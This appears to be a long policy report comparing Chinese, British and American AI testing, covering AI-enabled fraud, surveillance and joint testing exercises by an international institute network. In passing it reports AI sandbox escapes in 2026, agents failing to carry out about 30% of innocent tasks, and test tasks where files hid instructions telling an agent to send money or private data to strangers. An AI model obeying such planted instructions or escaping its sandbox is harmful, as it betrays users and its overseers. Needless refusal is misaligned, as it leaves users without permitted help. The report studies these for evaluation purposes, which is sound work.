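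Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's current rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, and want regulators to make catastrophic-risk evaluations mandatory. The revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 mentions monitoring and assessing AI risks, but Concordia AI judged that it creates no new binding duties for AI developers.

Western rules are stricter in places because of legislation in the EU and California. UK AISI and CAISI can't compel anyone. The European AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most powerful models, and California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. If a Chinese company and an American one each ignored their national institute's findings on biology, neither would break national law, though California might hold the American company accountable.

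Chinese developers have also published little about their own tests. Seventeen of them signed safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025, five more companies joined an updated version, which calls for stronger assessment of misuse in "frontier fields". DeepSeek signed the first version but not the second, according to AI Frontiers, which also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments at the Seoul summit had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication, but hasn't released the results.

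There were signs of change by late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, with sharing more about how it assesses risks, but the index's reviewers still found that disclosures fell short. They made similar complaints about the whole industry, including Western companies, saying that its tests covered too few risks, had weak validity and were far from independent.

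Tsinghua CISS noted that in 2026 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, spoke publicly about artificial general intelligence and the need for safety evaluation. Concordia AI reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that Kimi had placed restrictions on cyber offence. These decisions suggest that some Chinese developers now act on hacking risks without being required to, but they don't show that the same developers test their models for biological or chemical weapons risks.

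### Where the gap lies

Little of the remaining gap comes from a failure to recognise the dangers. In April 2026 Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin joined Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent Western AI scientists, in London to sign a statement on AI-driven cyber attacks and biological misuse. They warned that people with limited skills and no state backing could master some state-level hacking methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory are on the steering committee of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which includes assessing loss of control among its research priorities.

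Chinese institutions share this concern with the scientists who travel abroad. Tsinghua CISS devoted a March 2026 volume to how terrorists and criminals might misuse advanced AI. In its founding document, CnAISDA calls for early-warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks.

All this fits Brian Tse's view that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. But many of the Chinese experts don't make policy. In ChinaTalk's May 2026 discussion *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, one speaker said that the Chinese government had moved AI safety much higher on its agenda but hadn't made up its mind about it.

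CAICT's safety report is direct evidence that the two sides rank loss of control differently. According to AI Safety in China, the report acknowledges that artificial general intelligence could escape control, but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term. CAICT made that judgement before the sandbox escapes of 2026, and a disagreement about likelihood should shrink as evidence comes in. If CAICT keeps the ranking after those escapes, the two sides probably disagree about how much weight to give an unlikely disaster, and more test results won't resolve that.

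Resources also account for some of the difference between the two sides. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on evaluations that began in November 2023, before the Shanghai framework existed, and AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that Chinese work on evaluations was far less developed than British and American work. However, funding depends on how risks are ranked, so a small testing programme could reflect low priority as easily as a late start. It is also unclear why the Shanghai laboratory left biology and chemistry out of its 2026 update. The laboratory may have lacked the specialists, considered the results too sensitive to publish, or thought hacking and agents more urgent.

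The two sides differ most clearly in enforcement. The Chinese regulator already assesses models before release, so it could add a test for help with weapons without building a new system, but it hasn't visibly done so. This suggests that the government ranks weapons risk below other risks, at least when deciding what to make compulsory. It is weaker evidence of what officials privately fear, since they may doubt that anyone can yet measure the danger well enough to set a legal pass mark. Zhang and colleagues would answer that developers can commit to thresholds now and refine them later.

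Three kinds of evidence would help settle the question. CAICT could publish each model's scores on the frontier-safety part of its new benchmark, with enough detail about the method for outsiders to judge it. Budgets and staff numbers for biological testing would help distinguish a lack of money from a lack of interest. The strongest evidence would be a Chinese regulator holding back a model with acceptable political content because of what it could do in biology or hacking.

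The mandatory agent safety standard that China has begun drafting may provide some evidence sooner. If it requires developers to halt the release of any agent whose hacking or self-replication abilities exceed a set level, the gap in enforcement on loss of control will narrow considerably. If it only requires identity checks, limited permissions and human approval, China will regulate how companies use agents but leave testing for the most dangerous abilities voluntary. Either version could leave out biological and chemical weapons.

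## Fraud and surveillance: one harm both sides name, one that divides them

Fraud may be an easier place to begin joint work than pathogens, even though the British and American institutes rank it lower. Chinese police already arrest scammers together with the FBI, while China's regulator has no public test of whether a model helps people make weapons. Surveillance is also a deployment harm, and AI lowers its cost much as it lowers the cost of fraud. Joint work on it is less promising, because each government objects to the other's surveillance while keeping wide powers for itself.

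### What AI adds to a scam

The most lucrative scams can take weeks. A fraudster poses online as a friend or lover, then persuades the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform. *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes how scammers use AI in this process. Image generators make profile pictures that a reverse image search can't trace. Language models write opening messages in bulk and help one worker keep up many conversations at once. A Kenyan man whom traffickers had taken to a compound in Myanmar used ChatGPT to pass as a Texan cattle rancher, complete with local expressions.

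Cloned voices suit quicker crimes. In July 2025 a Florida woman got a call from someone who sounded like her daughter and said she had been in a car accident and needed $15,000 for bail. "I know my daughter's cry," the woman said later. The scammers had probably cloned the voice from clips on social media.

So far, AI seems to make scam workers more productive without replacing them. The commission found that gangs still traffic people into the compounds on a vast scale, and use AI to write the fake job advertisements that lure them. Some of its other evidence is weaker, such as a seller's claim, made in an advertisement, to have installed face-swapping software in more than 1,000 compounds.

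### How much of the loss involves AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center gave AI its own section for the first time in its report on 2025, which SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) summarises. The Chinese police figures in *China, U.S., UAE police jointly arrest 276 suspects in Dubai fraud crackdown* (Zhang, 2026) don't separate AI from other methods. Neither do the British figures that UK AISI's researchers cite in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026).

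| Country | Figure | Specific to AI? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $20.877 billion in reported cybercrime losses, 2025 | No | SecureWorld |
| United States | $893 million in losses and 22,364 complaints linked to AI, 2025 | Yes | SecureWorld |
| United States | At least $10 billion lost to scams based in Southeast Asia, 2024 | No | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
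| United Kingdom | £106 million a year lost to romance fraud | No | Mai and colleagues |
| United Kingdom | More than £10,000 lost in the average case of CEO impersonation | No | Mai and colleagues |
| China | 258,000 telecom fraud cases solved, 2025 | No | Zhang |
| China | About 78,000 people prosecuted for online fraud, 2024 | No | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |

AI therefore accounts for about 4% of reported American losses. The true share is probably higher, since victims often can't tell that software wrote the messages. The average loss is about $40,000 per AI complaint, compared with roughly $20,000 for all complaints. This difference doesn't show that AI doubles what a scammer can take, because the AI complaints involve a different mix of scams. Investment scams, which tend to be expensive, made up $632 million of the AI losses, or about 71%, according to iTnews'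 *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. They made up about 41% of losses overall.

The Chinese total counts solved cases, while the American total counts money that victims reported losing, so the two can't be compared to determine which country suffers more from AI-enabled fraud.

### How UK AISI tests for fraud

UK AISI has tested whether language models help with romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft. Mai and colleagues worked with police and policy experts on the tests, and wrote versions of each crime for a criminal without technical skills, one with such skills, and an organised group.

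Each test is a fixed conversation of twelve questions, two for each of six stages: planning, research on the target, forging identities, deceiving the victim, avoiding detection and expanding to more victims. The user admits to planning a crime in one version and asks for the same information under an innocent pretext, such as preparing a talk on security, in the other. Another model then grades every answer from 1 to 6 on how ready the material is to use, from a refusal to a tool that works with little human direction. It also grades, on a second scale from 1 to 6, how much the answer improves on a web search.

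The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* covers 20,088 such evaluations of 14 models. On the first scale, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. Another 5.6% scored 4 or more, the level at which a criminal could use the material immediately. Models gave more help with innocent-sounding questions than with openly criminal ones. Larger and newer models were not generally more helpful to criminals.

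The exception was "uncensored" models, which are open-weight models that someone has retrained to remove their safeguards. They gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of answers. This figure matters more than the average across models because a gang can choose which model it uses.

The reassuring overall result is also hard to reconcile with reports from the compounds. The US commission cites a Reuters investigation in which former scam workers named ChatGPT as the most-used AI tool. Both findings can be true, because the test rewards a model for producing finished materials or hard-to-find information, while a scam worker may mainly need fluent English at any hour. Mai and colleagues cite research warning that capability tests can misjudge risk if they ignore cost and scale.

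The test also covers only text, so it can't measure how much a cloned voice helps. The AI Security Institute has said it will extend its tests to audio, images and video, and to consumer apps built on larger models. In February 2026 it announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, a voice AI company. It also searches anonymised, publicly available records of AI use for signs of crime. The Home Office has separately commissioned reports for police on how criminals could use AI products, as it describes in *Keeping police one step ahead of criminals using AI*.

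### Chinese law and the reach of its police

China relies more on rules for the companies whose services scammers use to create or send messages. Its 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires banks, phone companies and internet platforms to detect and block scams. Under rules in force since January 2023, a service that lets users alter someone's face or voice must have those users get that person's consent. The 2025 labelling measures require AI services to mark synthetic content. These rules can stop a careless user or a reputable app, but a gang running an uncensored model on its own computers will ignore the consent and labelling requirements.

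The police also blocked 3.6 billion fraudulent calls and 3.3 billion scam texts in 2025, according to Zhang. Blocking that many requires screening many more, so China's success against fraud depends partly on a level of access to communications that people elsewhere might call surveillance.

Chinese law was slower to protect foreigners. A 2021 opinion from the Supreme People's Court covered scams run from abroad against people inside China but seemed to leave out foreign victims. The court closed that gap in July 2024, but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says enforcement remains weak. Some Chinese scammers who came home from Southeast Asia now work from apartments and target only foreigners. The commission found at least 40 court cases of this kind, which it believes are a small fraction of the total.

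### Joint raids without joint work on AI

Cooperation on fraud ought to be easier because Chinese, British and American citizens all lose money to it, the gangs cross borders, and a better way to catch romance scammers gives neither side's military much of an advantage. The two sides can already use each other's evidence that the harm exists. For example, the Chinese-led World Internet Conference study illustrates criminal misuse with an FBI warning about cloned voices of senior American officials.

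They also make arrests together. In April 2026 the FBI, the Dubai police and China's Ministry of Public Security broke up at least nine scam centres and arrested at least 276 people. The IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026) calls their cooperation unprecedented. Dubai's police led the raids, Thai police made one of the arrests, and Meta supplied information. San Diego prosecutors charged six people. The four of them in custody came from Myanmar and Indonesia, so neither the US nor China had to hand over its own citizens.

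A larger operation ran from January to April 2026 through INTERPOL, the international police organisation. Police in 97 countries and territories, including China, Britain and the United States, arrested 5,811 people and intercepted $293 million. China's Ministry of Public Security funded the operation, according to INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026). In July the FBI's director met China's police minister in Beijing, and both agreed to cooperate more closely. The Straits Times' *China's top police chief and FBI director pledge closer law enforcement cooperation* reports that China and the United States had just returned fugitives to each other, although they have no extradition treaty.

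The American and INTERPOL reports on these operations don't mention AI. Police seized accounts and arrested suspects, as they would have done if the scammers had written the messages themselves. Nothing in the reports suggests that investigators identified the models the gangs used, warned the developers or passed examples to a testing institute. Police are cooperating on fraud, but there is no sign yet of technical cooperation on the AI behind it.

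Distrust of each other's police is a serious obstacle. When American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian scam empire, in October 2025, they alleged that his group had bribed officials of China's police and state security ministries in exchange for protection and advance notice of raids. Three months later China had him extradited from Cambodia, so the man best placed to testify about the bribes is now in the custody of the government whose officials his group allegedly paid. The US commission concludes that Beijing cracks down selectively and ignores crimes against foreigners. The Dubai raids, in which Chinese police helped to shut centres that targeted Americans, are some evidence that Beijing does not ignore all such crimes.

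Evidence is also hard to move between the two countries. The commission notes that foreign victims almost never complain to the Chinese police, so Chinese prosecutors lack proof. The FBI has those complaints, and sharing them could help the Chinese police, who can reach the suspects. But the complaints contain victims' bank details and private messages. American officials have reason to be careful about what they send, because in 2023 the US Justice Department charged 34 officers of the same Chinese ministry with harassing dissidents online. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign police without official approval.

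China wants a more permanent arrangement. Its delegation discussed a global platform for police cooperation at an international fraud summit in March 2026, according to Global Times' *Police of China, US and UAE conduct first joint operation*. The commission would see a danger in such a platform, so even cooperation on fraud can turn into a dispute about surveillance. The commission argues that Beijing uses anti-scam partnerships to supply other governments with training and surveillance equipment, which strengthens authoritarian control and makes those governments depend on Chinese security services.

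### Three meanings of surveillance

People who complain about AI surveillance may mean a state watching its own population, companies collecting personal data, or a foreign power obtaining data through an AI product. Chinese and Western rules cover all three unevenly.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from identifying people in public places in real time by their faces or other physical traits. Police may still do so to search for missing people and victims of trafficking or abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use. The Act also bans anyone from building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras. However, it exempts national security and lets police search recorded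 footage under looser rules. It doesn't bind Britain, where police scan crowds with live facial recognition, or the United States.

China's facial recognition measures, in force since June 2025, mainly regulate companies. A business must have a specific purpose and a real need for the technology, and must offer another method to people who refuse a face scan. It must register with the authorities once it stores 100,000 people's faces, and it can't put the equipment in places such as hotel rooms or public toilets. In public places, anyone who installs facial recognition must need it for public security and put up a sign. The measures, which the police ministry issued jointly with the cyberspace regulator, don't require police to get a judge's approval to use the technology.

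Chinese and European rules on face scanning are fairly similar for a gym but very different for the police. If a gym in Hangzhou scanned faces at its street door, it would have to offer another way in to members who objected, while police scanning faces at the same door could cite public security. In Lyon, European data protection law would restrict the gym in a similar way, but the police would also need one of the three exceptions and, normally, prior approval.

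The third meaning, foreign access to data, has led to restrictions on both sides. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and Australia banned the company's products from government devices a few days later. Officials pointed out that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to help the intelligence services. The Chinese government has similar fears about American technology. In July 2025 its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in chips sold to China. Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

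Some of these disputes can be settled. South Korea's regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025 over how it handled personal data, then let them resume in April after the company made changes. But no privacy policy will satisfy a government that objects to Chinese intelligence law itself. A hospital that runs DeepSeek's open-weight model on its own servers avoids much of the problem, since it needn't send patients' data to the company.

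### Who has used models to watch people

Most public evidence about the use of language models in surveillance comes from the models' developers. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably based in China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug code for a monitoring tool. The users said the tool collected posts about protests in Western countries and sent reports to Chinese authorities. It appeared to run at least partly on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. In October 2025 OpenAI described another user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who wanted help planning a system to track Uyghurs by combining travel bookings with police records.

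In both cases ChatGPT helped with code or documents, and OpenAI did not report that ChatGPT had carried out the surveillance itself. The company also couldn't confirm everything the users claimed. Still, what the users wanted is plausible. If a person needs a minute to read and sort a post, 10,000 posts a day would occupy about 21 people full time, while a language model can sort them with almost no staff.

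These reports are lopsided because a developer can see misuse only of its own services and may not count a contract with its own government as misuse. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas. Critics would call that surveillance, but it probably wouldn't appear in an American company's report on malicious users.

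The British and American institutes scarcely examine surveillance. It isn't among the six risk domains in the AI Security Institute's research agenda, although some of the work on societal resilience could touch on it. No title in the institute's *Blog* up to 26 October 2026 mentions it. CAISI's mandate to look for back doors concerns foreign access to data, so it covers only the third meaning. When Britain renamed its institute, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) observed that the new remit was limited to harms with a clear perpetrator. A government that tracks dissidents is a clear perpetrator too, but an institute inside a government is badly placed to investigate that government's police. The Chinese testing bodies, all under state supervision, are even worse placed to do so.

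### Which of the two could come first

Fraud is the better starting point, provided the first exchanges contain no personal data. A Chinese laboratory and UK AISI could translate the same fraud questions, put them to the same open-weight models and compare the grades. Both would benefit, because safeguards that work in English may fail in Chinese. The Network has already included fraud in its tests of AI agents, though without China. Some secrecy would remain, since Mai and colleagues withheld their detailed map of how AI could assist each stage of a crime.

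A joint fraud test would show whether Chinese and British testers can agree on a scoring scale and publish a result that embarrasses a company from either country. It would do little to prepare institutes for testing models' knowledge of pathogens, where the answers may be secret. The first sign of progress might come from the police. If investigators in the next joint raid identified the models on the seized computers and told the developers, whether in Hangzhou or San Francisco, cooperation would extend to the AI used in the fraud. A Chinese conviction for defrauding Americans, based on complaints supplied by the FBI, would be good evidence that the two countries can cooperate despite their distrust.

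On surveillance, the institutes can realistically cooperate only on how companies handle personal data. They could test whether an AI agent leaks a customer's address or medical history, a question that Chinese and European regulators both ask. These tests would not show what police do with the same technology. To demonstrate wider cooperation, a government would have to let outsiders test the tools its security services use, and neither Beijing nor Washington has shown any sign of offering that.

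## What joint testing between institutes has achieved

Institutes can test a model together even if they rank risks differently. Members of the Network have run three joint testing exercises since November 2024. In the second and third, Britain led the work on hacking, which suits its priorities, while Singapore led on languages, fraud and leaks of personal data. The members learned a good deal about how to measure a model's behaviour, but did not try to agree on how bad a result must be before a developer should hold a model back. None of the exercises dealt with biological or chemical weapons, and almost all the members are allies of the United States, so the exercises are only a partial guide to how testing with China would go.

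### A new name and a smaller American role

The Network first met in San Francisco. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name, now shortened to NAAIMES, and Britain became its coordinator. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change also matched the renaming of the British and American institutes.

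Sources differ on how far the United States still takes part. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, writes that it "withdrew from joint testing commitments". That claim is stronger than official documents support. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the United States as a member in February 2026 and says CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists it as a member after a meeting in Seoul that summer.

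The United States seems to have stayed in the Network but stopped joining its tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records each member's role in every exercise. The Americans helped lead the first, contributed only to the analysis of hacking tests in the second, and took no part in the third, although it used hacking tests that CAISI had adapted. The Network had published no further exercise by October 2026, so the United States has had no later one to join.

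| Exercise | Models | Subjects | Who ran tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | School maths, reading, questions in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore | Scores on the same maths test differed by more than 5 points until the testers aligned their settings |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaking in 10 languages; hacking | Singapore, Britain, Japan, Australia | On average, 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable |
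| July 2025 | Four unnamed models, two for each subject area | Fraud and data leaks in 9 languages; hacking | Singapore, Britain, the EU, Australia, France, South Korea | On fraud and leaks, the two agents passed 46% and 23% of tasks on average |

### Three scores for one maths test

The first exercise shows most clearly how small choices can change a score. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples. Yet the model scored 96.4% in the American test and 89.9% in the Singaporean one, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

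The testers exchanged their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the difference to the limit on answer length and the rule a program used to pick the final answer out of the model's text.

Suppose a problem asks what 12 pencils cost at 35 cents each, and the model finishes its working with "so she pays $4.20 in total". A grading program that takes the last number in the text will mark this correct, but one that requires the number alone on the final line will mark it wrong. If the length limit cuts the model off halfway through the multiplication, neither program will find the answer.

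After the testers aligned these settings, the Singaporean score rose by 6.3 percentage points to 96.2%, although the model hadn't changed. The British score was 94.8%, still 1.6 points below the American one, a gap larger than the two institutes' stated margins of error combined.

For a second test, SQuAD2.0, each institute deliberately wrote its own instructions. The test checks reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether a model will invent an answer. The British institute gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore's institute gave basic instructions and four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The American institute refined detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the model scored 82.7.

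None of the institutes had made a mistake. The British result is closer to what an ordinary user might see, and the American one is closer to the best the model can do. If this had been a test of a dangerous skill with a threshold of 80, the model would have crossed it in the American test but not in the British or Singaporean ones. A threshold therefore means little until the institutes agree on how to run the test.

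The Network chose easy, harmless subjects for this pilot to examine the testing process, and it acknowledged that two of the three tests were probably already too easy for leading models. The third test, in 14 languages, gave a reason to include more countries. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, and the Americans, who ran the test, had supplied all the worked examples in English.

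### Translation and the automated judge

The second exercise, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a model's safeguards hold up outside English. The members translated about 700 English prompts on privacy, copyright, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking into nine other languages, from French and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili, producing more than 6,000 translations. Singapore tested two open-weight models with them. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people fluent in each language checked its judgments.

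Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaking. But both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

The automated judge was less reliable than these averages suggest. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The judge approved the model's practical advice, but the human reviewer thought the advice encouraged the user to go ahead.

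The effect of such disagreement on a score depends on its direction. Out of 1,000 Japanese answers, the judge and the reviewer would disagree on 189. If the judge were more lenient in every one of those cases, the score would be 18.9 points too high. If its mistakes were split equally between too lenient and too strict, they would cancel out and the score would look right, even though nearly a fifth of the individual verdicts were wrong.

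Even with perfect translations, testers from two countries can score the same answer differently because their laws differ. Canada's institute prepared the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong speakers, but its reviewers judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there and there was nothing wrong with a model helping.

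In the hacking part of the exercise, Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and on about 13,000 prompts from a French internal test. It ran each item ten times. All participants agreed on the instructions beforehand and used the British software Inspect, which saved much of the time spent reconciling results in the pilot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against taking any of the results as a sign that a model is unsafe or fit for release.

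### Agents that commit fraud or leak data

The third exercise moved from testing chat answers to testing agents. The Network published the results in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks in each of nine languages. In some, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. In a third kind, the agent could cause harm by accident. For example, it had to post a list of tweets, one of which contained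 a password. Kenya wrote ten tasks of its own on fraud, including phishing and impersonation.

The larger agent, a closed model, passed 46% of its tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight one passed 23%. An agent could fail without doing any harm, by refusing an innocent request or, in some tasks, by being unable to work its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. An institute worried about fraud would want separate figures for harm, needless refusal and incompetence, and Seah and colleagues recommend reporting pass rates for each type of scenario.

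Two automated judges did worse here than the single judge had on chat answers. One disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In Mandarin, unusually, both judges were stricter than the humans. The human reviewers also disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

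To test hacking ability, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and on an easier set of 79 tasks called Intercode, changing one setting at a time. The choice of test made the biggest difference to the results. Doubling an agent's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) hardly improved its success rate, and running each task more than five times did little to reduce uncertainty. Rewording the agent's instructions had no significant effect, while making its choices more random worsened one model's performance.

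A small institute can use these results to save money by running fewer and shorter attempts without losing much accuracy. But the results come from tests of models available in mid-2025. Newer agents can work productively for much longer, so testers should check the limits again before relying on them.

A more recent exercise suggests that two members can do useful work without the other eight. In January 2026, Singapore and South Korea reported on whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary work such as customer support (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). They used the same 12 tasks, but each built its own testing system.

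### Easier to agree on methods than on verdicts

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the eight points of consensus and five open questions that the Network published in February 2026. The members agreed that testers should decide beforehand what they are testing for, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are, and take account of different languages and cultures. They hadn't settled whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm, what to do first when money is short, or which results to withhold.

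France's institute later answered the question about money by advising testers to start with the decision their results will inform. This is sensible advice for a single institute, but it may lead institutes with different priorities to run separate tests. A government deciding how to warn bank customers needs a different test from a government deciding whether a model could help a terrorist.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, is the members' first joint guidance. It settles the kind of difference that arose over reading comprehension in the pilot. Under it, testers should always score answers the same way, but they may vary their instructions to the model to find the best it can do. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also omits tests of safeguards, agents and human uplift, which include the methods that bear most directly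 on weapons risk. Ten governments have thus agreed on much of how to produce a score on a simple test, but not on what should be done in response to the score.

Some differences in priorities also reappear in the scoring rules. Vij and colleagues found that reviewers needed clearer guidance on whether a detailed factual account of a crime amounts to encouraging it. Someone who thinks first of victims may say yes when someone who thinks first of free access to information says no. The members handled such cases by discussing them and refining their definitions, which was possible partly because the disagreements were narrow.

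It helped that most members already trusted one another. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea all have defence treaties with the United States, as do most EU countries. Singapore and Kenya don't, but both have close security ties with Washington. France let Britain run an unpublished internal hacking test, which it might not have done for a rival.

Most of the work, however, required little trust, because the testers mainly used public test questions, open-weight models and free software, all of which a rival could have downloaded. The alliance also didn't keep the United States in the third exercise. Trust between allies probably matters a lot for secret tests of weapons knowledge, which the Network hasn't publicly attempted, and much less for checking whether a model leaks a customer's address.

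### The argument over Chinese membership

China wasn't a founding member of the Network because CnAISDA didn't exist when the Network first met. American policy is probably part of the reason China still isn't a member. NIST states that CAISI takes part in the Network to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", among other aims, which would be hard to reconcile with Chinese membership.

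Chinese experts have attended some of the Network's meetings and worked with Singapore's institute on research priorities, but this contact has not included a joint test.

The best practical argument for admitting China is that the Network already tests models in Chinese without a mainland institution. Australia reran the Mandarin tests in the second exercise, and Canada assessed Cantonese. Singapore gives the Network fluent Mandarin speakers, but mainland reviewers would know how scams work in China and which requests would be illegal there. Chinese open-weight models also have users in every member country, and a Chinese institute may find it easier than a foreign one to persuade their developers to fix a flaw. Excluding China protects few secrets as long as the Network publishes its methods.

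Opponents can reply that members would speak less freely with a Chinese delegation present, and that France might withhold its next unpublished test. The United States might leave, and the Network would then lose the government with the closest access to most leading developers. It is unclear whether CnAISDA could commit its own members to anything. A Chinese tester may also count forbidden political opinions as harmful content, which would be a much wider disagreement than the one over Eliot's copyright.

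The objections to China becoming a full member of the Network are stronger than those to it joining a single exercise. The fear of losing secrets hardly applies to a public test of an open-weight model, and the testers could leave out political content. But the American objection is to China's presence itself, so changing what is tested won't remove it. Full membership therefore looks unlikely while the US government sees the Network partly as a way to limit Chinese influence.

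China could instead join only part of the testing, as some members already do. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. Canada mostly translated prompts and reviewed answers, and Singapore ran the tasks that Kenya wrote. A Chinese laboratory could review Mandarin answers without learning anything sensitive.

Adan and colleagues warn that participants who contribute work without running the tests can't set their own priorities or repeat the results. Kenya, for example, had no documented way to rerun its own fraud tasks. China has capable laboratories and its own computing power, so it would have little reason to accept such a role, which its officials could fairly call second-class.

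An exercise between two or three institutes, outside the Network's formal structure, would avoid both problems. Singapore is the most plausible host, because it has led or co-led every joint exercise and has working relations with scientists in Beijing and Shanghai. Companies and other outside organisations also attended the Network's meetings in San Diego and Seoul, so a Chinese laboratory could perhaps attend a technical session without its government joining the Network.

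### What a first exercise with a Chinese laboratory would have to show

Suppose Singapore's institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested two open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, on the same fraud tasks in Mandarin and English. Each institute would first run every task five times on its own computers. Their scores would probably differ, as the American and Singaporean scores did in the pilot, and a five-point gap at this stage would not be a reason for suspicion.

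The two sides would then have to exchange code and full logs and explain the gap. The Americans and Singaporeans needed the logs to discover that a rule for reading answers and a length limit had lowered the model's score by six points. A Chinese and a Western laboratory facing such a gap might each suspect the other of favouring its own country's model. If they could narrow the gap to one or two points, they would match what close partners achieved in 2024. The exercise would fail if either side refused to share its logs, however similar the scores looked.

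Reviewers from both sides would also have to judge a sample of the answers without seeing each other's verdicts or the automated judge's. Some disagreement is normal, so the two sides should compare how often a Chinese reviewer disagrees with a Singaporean one with how often two Singaporean reviewers disagree with each other. If the Chinese and Singaporean reviewers disagree much more often, the two sides mean different things by fraud and should agree on a definition before they publish a score.

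Singapore and the Shanghai laboratory should agree in writing beforehand on the tasks, the settings and how they will report poor results. After the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean testers also discussed registering their plans in advance. The hardest test of the agreement would be whether the Shanghai laboratory published the results if the Chinese model did worse. Singapore would find it easier to publish because neither model would be its own, which is a good reason to include an American or British institute the second time.

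In the fraud exercise, neither side would have to say which model is safe enough to release, or whether fraud matters more than pathogens. If it worked, a second exercise could cover hacking and use Cybench. Both governments rank hacking as a high risk. Cybench's challenges are public, so neither side would give the other anything it couldn't already download.

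## What rivals can share without strengthening each other

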